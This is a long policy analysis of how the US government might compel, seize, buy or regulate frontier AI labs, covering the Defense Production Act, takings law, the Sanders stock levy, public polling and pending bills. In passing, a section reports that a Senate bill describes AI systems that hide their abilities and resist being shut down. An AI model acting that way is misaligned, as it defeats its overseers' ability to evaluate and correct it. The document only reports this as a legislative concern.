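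The House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced by five members in February, would limit the president's control over the civilian supply of a material to one year. The president could extend this by up to 180 days by reporting to Congress that national defence required it. A central project that depended on chip rationing could therefore use it for about 18 months at most.

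The president could use these powers only in a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service reads this condition as covering priority orders in general. But the bill adds the condition to the clause on civilian supply, so a court might apply it only there. Either way, the limit would be weak, because presidents can declare a national emergency without asking Congress first.

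The bill's limits on shareholding are stricter. The government could not use the DPA to raise its total holding in a company to 15% or more. It could buy shares only in companies that could not raise private money on reasonable terms, and would have to sell them as soon as was commercially feasible. OpenAI and Anthropic have had no trouble finding investors, so the bill would practically rule out using the DPA to buy shares in either. A Senate defence committee also wants limits on the Pentagon's shareholdings and a board to oversee them (Williams, 2026, *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*).

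### Three demands on a lab

Rozenshtein's analysis of Hegseth's threat shows that the government's legal position depends mainly on whether it orders a lab to supply a product the lab already sells or to make a new one.

If the Pentagon only wanted faster access to Claude, it would have a very strong case. Anthropic would provide the model it sells to everyone else and serve the government first. This is how officials normally use the Act.

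A demand to drop the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons is harder to classify. The government could argue that the product stays the same because only the contract changes, not the weights. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of the product and that it offers nobody a version of Claude without them. The regulations generally let a company reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept its usual terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can override that. The president may also allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Rozenshtein thinks this broad wording slightly favours the government, though neither side would be sure to win.

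If Claude still refused some military requests, the government might order Anthropic to retrain it, but its legal case would then be much weaker. A retrained model looks like a new product, and the regulations normally let companies reject orders for things they do not supply. Baker argues that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant to make companies supply such things. The Supreme Court has also been sceptical of presidents who claim vast powers under vague laws, and it recently struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs on that basis. The government's best reply is that the Act defines "services" to include developing critical technology.

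The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A judge in New York refused to order it, ruling that the government was asking for a power Congress had chosen not to give it. But the FBI was relying on a general law about court orders, whereas the DPA expressly lets the president compel companies to act. The government would therefore start from a stronger position against Anthropic than it had against Apple.

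Forced retraining could also violate the First Amendment. If deciding how a model should respond is like editing a newspaper, an order to remove the model's objections to mass surveillance would force the company to express values it rejects. In 2024 the Supreme Court accepted in *Moody v. NetChoice* that some decisions about what a website's algorithms display are protected speech, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends. Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic does not settle whether training a model is speech, because her free-speech finding was that the government had punished the company for its criticism.

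A threat can work even if the government would lose in court. A lab that ignored an order would risk prosecution, so Rozenshtein expects it to obey under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order. That can take days, and the lab's lawyers could not promise that the judge would agree. Baker observes that the "availability of potential authority" is sometimes enough to get a company to cooperate.

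Anthropic refused anyway, and Hegseth blacklisted it instead of using the Act. The threat failed against a rich company that had already decided which two limits to defend. It might well succeed against a smaller lab, or over a demand the lab cared less about.

### Why a president could not simply seize a lab

None of these orders would make the government the owner. The main obstacle to a seizure is a 1952 Supreme Court ruling, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. That April, President Truman had ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills because a strike threatened steel supplies during the Korean War. The Court ruled 6–3 that he had no power to do this without authorisation from Congress.

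Judges still rely on Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in the case. Jackson thought a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. Truman was in the weakest position, because in 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize factories to settle strikes and decided against it.

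A president who seized OpenAI would probably be in a similar position to Truman when he seized the steel mills, since Congress once provided a requisition power and then let it expire in 1953. Government lawyers could answer that Congress was not making a decision about AI when it did so. They might also argue that a model capable of attacking the country's computer networks is a more urgent problem than a steel strike. Judges might be more willing to accept that argument during a war, although Truman lost his case during the Korean War.

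The Military Selective Service Act still lets the president take over a plant, but only if its owner refuses a compulsory order for goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. A data centre might count as a plant. It is much less clear that access to an AI model counts as goods, or that a model sold to millions of people could qualify as exclusively for the armed forces.

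Courts would also find it harder to undo the seizure of an AI lab than the seizure of a steel mill. Truman's government held the steel mills for about eight weeks and then returned them. If officials held a lab for that long, they could copy its weights and code and question its engineers. A judge could order them to delete the copies, but would struggle to check that they had deleted every one. A lab's lawyers would need to stop a seizure within hours, because winning the case two months later would not restore the company's secrets.

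### How Congress authorised earlier takeovers

Presidents have controlled whole industries with Congress's permission. In December 1917 President Wilson took over the railways under a 1916 law that let the government run transport in wartime. Shareholders still owned the railway companies while federal officials ran the trains. Congress then agreed to pay each company a yearly rent based on its average operating income over three earlier years. The companies got their railways back in March 1920.

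Congress could take temporary control of the AI labs in the same way, without buying them, but it would need a different formula for the rent. The railways had years of operating income, whereas OpenAI expected to make a loss in 2026. A rent based on past income would be zero, and investors who valued the company at over a trillion dollars would certainly sue for more.

Congress chose public ownership of atomic energy in a 1946 law that gave the Atomic Energy Commission a monopoly. This cost little because the government had built most of the industry during the war and had few private owners to compensate. In 1954 Congress let companies own reactors under licence, but the government kept ownership of the fuel until the 1960s. So the civilian uses of AI that Aschenbrenner expects after an emergency could take many years to arrive, even after Congress decided to let companies take part.

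### What the owners would be owed

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Courts normally set the amount at the property's market value on the day of the taking. The rule can cover information as well as buildings and chips. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that the chemical company Monsanto could have a property right in secret research data, so model weights and training code would probably count as property too.

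Courts also ignore any fall in value caused by the prospect of the taking, so a president could not announce a takeover, wait for the shares to crash and then pay the lower price. Owners would find it harder to recover losses from earlier measures. If the government had blacklisted a lab or blocked its exports a year before seizing it, the owners would have to prove that this was part of the plan to take it over.

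OpenAI's most recent valuation is $1.25 trillion, the figure at which it was trying to raise money in December 2026. Anthropic's value changes daily now that its shares trade publicly, so for simplicity we assume it is worth the same as OpenAI. The table leaves out Google DeepMind, which has no market price of its own.

The federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $1.07 trillion for the military.

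| What the government would buy | Price | Share of yearly federal spending | Compared with the defence bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5% of OpenAI** | $62.5 billion | About 1% | 6% of it |
| **All of OpenAI** | $1.25 trillion | 18% | 1.2 times as much |
| **OpenAI and a second lab of equal value** | $2.5 trillion | 36% | 2.3 times as much |

The government would almost certainly borrow the money. At 4% interest, a debt of $2.5 trillion would cost $100 billion a year. Taxpayers would own two valuable companies in return, but they would bear the loss if researchers left and the companies fell behind, as Hallard fears.

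The government would also take on the companies' contracts, including Anthropic's commitments of roughly $900 billion. Revenue from customers could cover some of those payments if they stayed. If Congress cancelled the contracts to save money, the cloud companies and chipmakers could also demand compensation.

Taking control of the labs without buying all their shares might be much cheaper. Congress could transfer the OpenAI Foundation's right to appoint directors to a public body, or take over the Anthropic founders' special voting share together with the Long-Term Benefit Trust's right to fill board seats. Nobody has ever sold these rights, so a court would have no market price to go by. Other shareholders would probably sue too, arguing that government control had reduced the value of their stock.

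### Whether the Sanders levy is a tax or a taking

Senator Sanders's bill would avoid paying for shares by calling the transfer of half of each company's stock a tax. The Fifth Amendment does not require compensation for ordinary taxes, even high ones. But courts consider how a measure works as well as what Congress calls it.

Supporters of the Sanders levy could rely on *Flint v. Stone Tracy Co.* (1911), in which the Supreme Court upheld a federal tax on companies as a charge for doing business in corporate form. The levy falls on companies that earn more than a set amount from AI, so lawyers could defend it as a charge for doing that kind of business. They could add that the companies would issue new shares and keep all their chips, cash and code.

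Opponents would probably start with *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, decided in 2015. An old farm programme required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop, 47% in one year, to keep prices high. The Supreme Court ruled that this was a taking, even though growers might receive some of the proceeds when the government sold the raisins. New shares differ from a harvested crop, but issuing them would halve every existing owner's stake in the company. The government would also receive votes and board seats, which have more to do with running a company than with raising revenue.

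Courts could strike down the Sanders levy even if it counts as a tax. The Constitution requires Congress to divide "direct" taxes, except taxes on income, among the states by population. The Supreme Court has treated taxes on property as direct. The levy depends on how much stock a company has, not how much it earns, so a company could owe it while losing money. Congress could not sensibly divide such a levy by population, because AI companies are concentrated in a few states.

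No court has ruled on a levy quite like this one, but as written it looks vulnerable to a legal challenge. A cash tax on AI profits would be much safer legally, and Congress could let companies pay it in shares. But the public would then have no guarantee of getting shareholder votes, which Sanders wants as much as the money.

A court that found the levy unconstitutional might block it. If it let the transfer go ahead as a taking, the Treasury would owe the owners the value of their lost shares. Sanders's office puts the fund's starting value at $7 trillion, so the compensation could roughly equal a year of federal spending.

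## What the public wants

Congress would have to authorise and fund most kinds of takeover, so voters' views matter. Americans have become wary of AI and of the companies that make it. People who dislike AI might refuse to pay for a government version of it, or they might be glad to see the government take the companies from their owners.

A voter might want a share of the money AI earns, limits on what AI companies can do, government orders to the labs, or a state programme to build AGI. Someone could favour a yearly dividend and strict safety rules but strongly oppose a government AGI project. Pollsters have often asked about limits, fairly often about sharing the wealth, and only occasionally about government orders. Apparently none has asked a national sample about a state AGI programme.

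### A share of the wealth

Supporters of the Sanders bill can point to the *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), a poll of 1,690 adults by the survey company Verasight on 18 and 19 June. Half of them read that "a Senator" had proposed making AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". The other half read the same question with Sanders's name in it. The proposal had 69% support when the senator was anonymous and 64% when it was Sanders.

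Chance alone could produce a gap of about five points between two groups of that size, so the name may have made no difference overall. But it probably put off some Republicans. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports Republican support of 59% without the name and 48% with it.

The question made the proposal easy to support. It had no "not sure" option, gave no argument against the idea and mentioned no costs. Gizmodo's *Over 2/3 of Americans Support Bernie Sanders-Style AI Stock Ownership Plan* points out that Sanders's plan would also give the public votes and board seats, but respondents weren't told this. Polling began on the day Sanders introduced the bill, so few respondents could have heard much criticism of it. TNW's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* (2026) warns that redistribution usually polls better as a general idea than as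 a specific plan.

An earlier poll suggests how much the wording could matter. In February 2025 RMG Research asked 1,000 registered voters about a "sovereign wealth investment fund owned by the federal government". According to Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025), 36% were in favour, 37% were against and 27% were not sure. Only 10% could correctly explain what a sovereign wealth fund is.

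The RMG question didn't mention AI or ask companies to hand over anything, so the comparison is imperfect. But if 27% of Verasight's respondents had also chosen "not sure", in equal proportions from each side, support would have fallen from 69% to about 50%, and opposition from 31% to about 23%. Supporters would still outnumber opponents by about two to one, but they might no longer be a majority.

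Sharing the wealth also looks less dominant when people are offered other policies. In July, Verasight showed 1,000 adults seven ideas and let them tick any they would ask policymakers to adopt (*Americans want policymakers to focus on AI*, 2026). The most popular was a tax on AI companies and data centres to fund a dividend for every American, but only 39.9% ticked it. Just 8.7% wanted the government to do nothing.

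Many people may care more about finding work than about dividends. In a Milken Institute and Harris poll, 80% wanted the government to start preparing programmes to help workers through the transition. Kornbluh and Rodney (2026), who both work for the poll's sponsors, conclude in *80% of Americans want AI workforce programs now* that workers want this help, "not a check to sit it out".

On 22 August 2025, as President Trump announced the government's stake in Intel, PUP Research asked 600 people about similar investments. The Washington Times (2025) reported that 62% thought the government "should have a stake" in national-security companies that receive taxpayer support. Respondents were judging a stake in return for public money, which is easier to defend than taking half of a company that received no public money.

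Among Republicans, 83% favoured those stakes, while 51% of Democrats opposed them. The pattern reversed on the Sanders proposal, which 82% of Democrats favoured even when Verasight left out his name. The proposals differ, but voters of both parties seem to like public ownership more when their own side suggests it.

### Limits on AI companies

Support for tighter rules is broader and bipartisan. In Verasight's June survey, 89% wanted independent experts to review the most powerful AI systems before release, and 81% would let the federal government block a system that posed a risk, including 83% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans. These questions had no "not sure" option either.

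Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 86% of adults polled in September supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed it. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, polled 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. The Miami Herald reported that 76% of Democrats, 64% of Republicans and 63% of independents in that poll supported a formal government review of new models.

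Most people also want AI to develop more slowly. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% thought it was too slow. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports majorities for "too quickly" in both parties. When Quinnipiac asked how fast companies should develop powerful AI, 47% wanted them to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop until its safety could be evaluated. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) also found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it.

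None of this requires the government to own anything. Congress could satisfy nearly all of these voters with a licensing law.

YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over for Anthropic in November and December 2025, and 71% thought the government should be involved in "the development and regulation of AI". This widely quoted figure is easy to misread because the phrase covers both safety inspections and a state-run lab. When YouGov asked about eight specific areas, majorities wanted more than a minimal government role only in privacy and child safety, according to Anthropic (2026).

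### Government orders to the labs

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic led to the most direct polling on whether the government should be able to command an AI company. Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults on 25 February 2026, the day after Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, sponsored the poll.

ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) found that 45% of respondents opposed using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply, 35% supported it and 20% were unsure. A majority (53%) thought companies should be free to ban uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while only 29% thought they should have to give the military full access. But 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute, so many were probably forming an opinion as they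 answered.

A Verasight poll in June seemed to find the opposite. It asked who should have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety, and 49% chose the government, 15% chose the companies and 35% were unsure.

The most likely explanation is that people side with whoever wants the tighter limit. In February that was Anthropic, and in June, when Anthropic's newest models were forced offline, it was the government. If this is right, voters would support orders that restrain a lab but not orders that make it drop its own restraints. But the two questions also differ in other ways, and nobody has tested the explanation directly.

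Party loyalty also matters. Republicans supported using emergency laws against AI companies by 54% to 29%, while Democrats opposed it by 57% to 28%. When Verasight asked about the final say without describing a particular order or naming an official, the two parties gave almost identical answers. Opinion seems to divide once people can picture which president would give the orders. A takeover could therefore lose many of its supporters at the next change of government.

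### A state programme to build AGI

The closest thing to a direct question about nationalising AI appears in a September 2026 poll of Democratic voters by the Center for Strategic Politics. A writer at the People's Policy Project, a left-wing think tank that favours public ownership, commissioned the poll. The think tank's *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026) reports that far more of these voters supported "public ownership and operation" of AI than opposed it. The article describes support for taking over the railways as a slight majority but doesn't describe support for AI that way, which suggests that many voters were undecided.

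This is useful evidence about Democrats' views on public operation of AI as well as on profiting from it, but it doesn't cover Republicans or independents. Public operation could also mean a cheap public chatbot, which has little in common with a secret project to reach superintelligence before China.

A project like Aschenbrenner's would face difficulties because many people don't want anyone to build superintelligence, and beating China is not their main concern. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported that over half of US voters opposed companies building it. Some of these voters might trust a government project more, but others presumably object to the technology itself.

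Verasight asked about six possible dangers, and falling behind China worried people least. A quarter were very concerned about it, compared with 46% for AI that humans can't control and 51% for large cyberattacks. Among adults under 30, 49% were not concerned about China at all.

Public Citizen, an advocacy group that tracks AI polling, lists a survey in which people preferred caution over "moving forward on AI as fast as possible" in order to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The cautious option mentioned threats against the United States. A project presented as a way to keep dangerous AI out of hostile hands might therefore be more popular than one presented as a way to get powerful AI first.

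**Trust in government.** Few people trust either AI companies or the federal government to make decisions about AI. In Anthropic's survey, 15% trusted AI companies to do so, 20% trusted the federal government and 43% trusted independent experts. In a May 2026 CBS News and YouGov survey of 2,064 adults, two-thirds thought government policy would probably or certainly not ensure that people used AI appropriately (CBS News, *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, 2026). By late September, only 31% approved of how Trump was dealing with AI, and 39% trusted neither party to handle it well.

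In Verasight's survey, 30% of respondents trusted the government more to judge whether a model was safe, and 14% trusted Anthropic more. The other 56% didn't know enough to have a view. Judging a model is also a smaller job than building one, so people who trust the government to judge models may not want it to build them.

In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters conducted between 12 and 15 June, 52% chose big tech as the greater threat to the country's future and 47% chose big government (*Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*). In 2019, 35% chose big tech and 58% big government. Big tech's five-point lead is within the margin of error, but the change since 2019 is far too large to be chance.

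That change makes a takeover seem more politically feasible. But nearly half of voters still fear big government more than big tech, and a nationalised lab would be both. Fox News did not ask how they would feel about that combination.

### Opposition to data centres

Americans have turned against data centres near their homes much faster than they have turned against AI. In December 2025, a poll of 1,000 registered voters for Navigator Research found opinion evenly divided (Cousens, Smith and Russell, *Views of AI and data centers*, 2025). The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center then tracked the change in two surveys, one in February and March (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 2026) and one in June and July (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

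| Poll | Dates | Sample | Oppose | Support | Neither or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cousens and colleagues | December 2025 | 1,000 registered voters | 32% | 36% | 32% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026 | 1,330 adults | 49% | 21% | 30% |
| Fox News | June 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | 67% | 32% | About 1% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026 | 1,320 adults | 61% | 14% | 25% |

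All of these questions were about data centres in the respondent's own area, but the answer options differed. Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed construction, and at least a quarter chose that option. Fox News seems not to have offered it, which may be why it found both more opposition and more support than Annenberg did at about the same time.

The two Annenberg surveys are the best evidence of change because they used the same question and mostly the same people. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in four months, and by 15 points among Republicans, from 39% to 54%. Over the same period, expectations of AI's effect on the country hardly changed. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, which could be chance. A researcher at the Annenberg Public Policy Center called the contrast striking in the centre's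 *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply*.

Dislike of data centres is partly a separate problem from dislike of AI. Quinnipiac polled 1,397 adults in March, and 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) lists electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%) as the most common reasons. A government data centre would use just as much electricity and water.

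Navigator also compared two replies to the argument that America should build more data centres. A call to protect consumers and the environment and make technology companies pay their fair share had a net score of +44, compared with +4 for a call to slow or stop construction. That suggests a government could win people over by paying for the extra electricity itself. But Navigator ran the test before most of the rise in opposition, so the result might be different now.

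### Would hostility slow a takeover or speed it up?

A hostile public could delay a state project by denying it land, power and money. A national project on the scale Berg and Ho describe would need huge data centres, and most Americans don't want one nearby. People who expect AI to harm them are also unlikely to welcome higher taxes or more government debt to pay for it. Pooling the labs' existing chips would avoid some of the building but make the project smaller.

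The same hostility could help a politician who promised to take AI away from its current owners. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Only 9% of Verasight's respondents thought the companies proposed regulations mainly to protect the public. A president who took control of such unpopular companies after a serious accident might face little protest.

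Differences between age groups offer some support for the idea that hostility to AI makes people want to take over the companies. In Annenberg's summer survey, adults under 30 were the most likely to oppose a local data centre, at 70%, and the most likely to expect AI to harm the country. They were also the most supportive of the stock transfer in Verasight's survey, with 81% in favour compared with 62% of people over 65. However, young people are also further to the left and own fewer shares, so they might favour the transfer whatever they thought of AI.

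The polls fit both predictions because the predictions are about different policies. Public hostility probably makes it easier for a government to take part of the companies' wealth or restrain them, but harder for it to build AGI faster. Aschenbrenner's project would need new data centres, a great deal of public money and voters who care about beating China, and public opinion on each of these is either unfavourable or untested. A Sanders-style fund has a much better chance, partly because it would appear to cost voters nothing.

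Public support for full nationalisation is harder to judge. People might like that it would punish the companies, but the government would have to buy them. Buying two labs worth $1.25 trillion each would cost about $7,350 per American. No pollster has told respondents about a cost like that and then asked whether they still support nationalisation.

### A survey that could settle it

A better survey would start by measuring how people feel about AI, their local data centres and their party. It would then show each person one of four proposals, chosen at random: stricter rules for private labs, a public fund holding half the shares, government purchase of the labs, or a single state project to build AGI. Half of each group would see the word "nationalise" and the other half a milder description. Since "nationalise" doesn't fit the stricter rules, the two versions there could be "government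 control" and "safety rules".

Respondents would have a "not sure" option. After their first answer, they would learn the likely cost, read the best argument on each side and hear that the plan might put a data centre in their area. They would then answer again. The survey could also vary whether a Republican or a Democratic president would be in charge, to measure the effect of party loyalty.

The important comparison is between people who dislike AI and people with similar politics who don't. If hostility to AI helps nationalisation, those who dislike AI should support government purchase more than the others do, even after they learn the price. If hostility blocks it, their support should start lower or fall further when they learn the price, especially for the state project.

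Testing four proposals in two wordings would require eight groups. Each group would need roughly 1,600 people to detect a five-point difference reliably, or nearly 13,000 in all. That is large for a poll, but only a quarter of the number YouGov surveyed for Anthropic. Varying the president's party as well would require more people.

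## What elected officials want and what they can pass

Most members of Congress who have proposed AI laws want to regulate the labs, and few have said that the government should own one. Even the modest bills have stalled. President Trump's officials have pressured the labs without waiting for a new law.

### The bill that mentions nationalisation

On 29 September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would create a programme in the Energy Department to test advanced AI. If superintelligence seemed likely, the programme would have to propose ways to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures".

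Under that wording, the department would only write a list of options, and Congress would need to pass another law to nationalise anything. Even so, two senators from opposing parties had put nationalisation into a bill almost nine months before Bernie Sanders introduced his.

The department might have to consider the option sooner than the word "superintelligence" suggests, because the bill's definition covers what many researchers would call AGI. The AI only has to match people at most tasks, work alone for long periods and be potentially able to change itself in ways that escape human control.

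The testing programme would also give the government some of what it would need for a takeover. Developers of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations would have to hand over their code, training data and model weights if the Energy Department asked. A company that refused could not release the model and would pay at least $1 million a day. There is no pass mark, so a company that cooperated could still release a model that did badly. But the department could end up with copies of the country's most powerful models, and would then mainly lack the staff.

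The threshold would already miss most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if a resolution approving it passed Congress and became law.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, has been working on a different bill. A year later, Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it".

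### The Sanders bill and the safety bills

Roll Call thought Sanders's plan to take half of each large AI company's stock was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Sanders said in June that he was discussing the plan with other senators but had not spoken to the White House. Trump and OpenAI like the idea of a public stake, but neither has endorsed one this large.

By late autumn Sanders was also calling for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). The article reports that he declared a "national emergency", which a senator has no legal power to do. A pause could sharply reduce the value of the shares in his proposed fund, and voters who supported the fund for its yearly payments might not welcome that.

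The main safety bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House in July. They had published a first attempt, a 269-page draft, in June, but the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act has two levels of regulation. A frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to publish a safety plan, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need an assessment by an outside organisation. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license these organisations and could revoke the licence of one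 that lost its independence from the industry.

The assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, objects that the developer would make this judgement first, despite having a strong incentive to release the model. ARI credits the bill for letting the government halt a release.

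ARI also dislikes that the bill would permanently override some state AI laws, whereas the June draft would have done so for three years. Other advocates were more positive because the new version would override fewer state laws. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI called it "meaningfully better" than the draft in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

The bill would do less to reassure critics of concentrated state power. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the "lawful activity of the Federal Government". The bill also uses a compute threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, which the under secretary could raise but not lower.

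In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

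The court requirement would make it harder for officials to stop a dangerous model quickly, and also harder for a president to block a model for political reasons. But it would apply only to formal orders, not to informal requests for a delay.

A separate House bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would go further in the other direction. It would require powerful models to have a "kill switch" and give the Department of Homeland Security new power to order shutdowns. The power to switch off a lab's main product would give the department a great deal of influence over the lab, whoever owned it.

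**Stalled talks in the Senate.** On 10 September, senators from both parties expected to introduce a safety bill as early as the following week (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). Cruz and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, were working on it with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. By 29 September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said the parties still disagreed about the text and that his committee could not consider the bill until after the November election.

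### What Trump has said and done

Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI testing on his first day back in office in 2025, but by June 2026 he was asking labs to submit their models for voluntary review. In September he dismissed warnings that AI could wipe out humanity as a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy".

Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes another of his posts from that month, in which he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He added that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". So he opposed new laws while claiming wide authority over the labs for himself. People who fear concentrated power would probably prefer a strict law, because it would at least limit what the president could demand.

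Late in September Trump hosted the heads of AI companies at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord. Fortune describes it as a form of self-policing. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. (Trump had recently ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".)

The task force has 120 days to report, until about 1 February 2027. According to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, the report will cover AI's risks and opportunities and what the federal government should be responsible for. It will also examine how the government handles disclosures of security breaches. The task force will recommend how agencies can respond better using their existing powers, so Congress would not need to approve the recommendations.

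One of the group's three vice chairs is Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. Another is Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, whose members the president can now dismiss. Under its charter, the group is to plan for AI-enabled threats while preventing "overregulation and regulatory capture".

Clayton does not want to slow AI down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that new models needed more time for evaluation, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Clayton replied that no American should think a coordinated slowdown was a good strategy, and later said "the risk of not being first is high" (Riley, 2026, *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*).

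This counts against the argument that a single project would be safer. Aschenbrenner expected the government to be better than start-ups at deciding when to pause. But in September the heads of three leading labs asked for more time, and the official about to take charge of AI policy opposed it. The companies may have had commercial reasons too, and they could have slowed down without his permission. Still, a project run by this administration would probably not have used its lead to be cautious.

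Trump's tone softened in early November, when he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported. He has fairly consistently preferred voluntary deals and his own authority to legislation, and he has not said that he wants to take over a lab.

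### The split among Republicans

Republican populists distrust large technology companies and worry about what AI will do to workers and families. In a press release quoted by FedScoop, Hawley said Congress must not let "national security, civil liberties, and labor protections" take second place to AI. His bill lists serious damage to the labour market as an AI incident, alongside loss of control and attacks by foreign enemies. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Sanders both spoke at the "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington in September.

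The party's free-market wing is closer to the industry. House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", and that the United States would lose its advantage over China under a moratorium. David Sacks, who warned that nationalisation would fuse corporate and state power, advises Clayton's task force from outside the government.

Other Republicans are somewhere in between. Thom Tillis, a retiring senator from North Carolina, rejected Trump's "hoax" label and wanted the industry to start "a kind of Manhattan Project" in which the companies would work out their own rules, some of which Congress could later write into law. Aschenbrenner used the same comparison to argue for putting the government in charge.

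Populist Republicans could help Democrats pass a testing law. They are less likely to vote for nationalisation, because people who distrust both Silicon Valley and Washington have little reason to combine the power of the two.

Surveys of officials offer limited help because they concern regulation more than ownership. Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local officials across the United States in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Most supported government oversight of AI, and Republicans moved towards majority support between the two surveys. Many officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. The newer survey is now three years old, and local officials do not vote on federal laws.

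### Whether security officials saw it first

A March 2025 forecast said that elected officials might be slow to see what AGI could do, and that national security staff would notice first because they think more about the balance of power. It suggested that control might begin informally, with two officials visiting each lab, saying that their bosses just wanted to follow its progress, and mentioning that nobody wanted to involve Congress or the president.

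Some events in 2026 fit this pattern. The Pentagon tried to force Anthropic to change its terms months before the House published a draft safety bill. In the spring, officials cited security when they objected to wider access to Claude Mythos. In the autumn, Clayton called AI a national security issue only weeks after Trump called fears of extinction a hoax.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is weak evidence that security officials understood AGI. The military wanted fewer restrictions on a tool it already used, as it might from any important supplier. Clayton's main stated worry was that another country might get there first. Someone can worry about that without expecting AI to take over research or become hard to control.

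Some elected officials also noticed early. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote a legal definition of superintelligence more than six months before Anthropic announced Mythos. Their bill describes AI systems that hide their abilities, resist being shut down and threaten humanity's existence. The head of the Commerce Department, rather than of an intelligence agency, reportedly warned Altman not to release GPT-5.6.

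The forecast was therefore more accurate about who would act than about who would understand superintelligence. Two senators who understand it still need a majority to pass a bill, whereas a cabinet secretary can act the same day. Security agencies may also have understood it much earlier than their public statements suggest, since most of their work is secret.

### What stands in the way of a law

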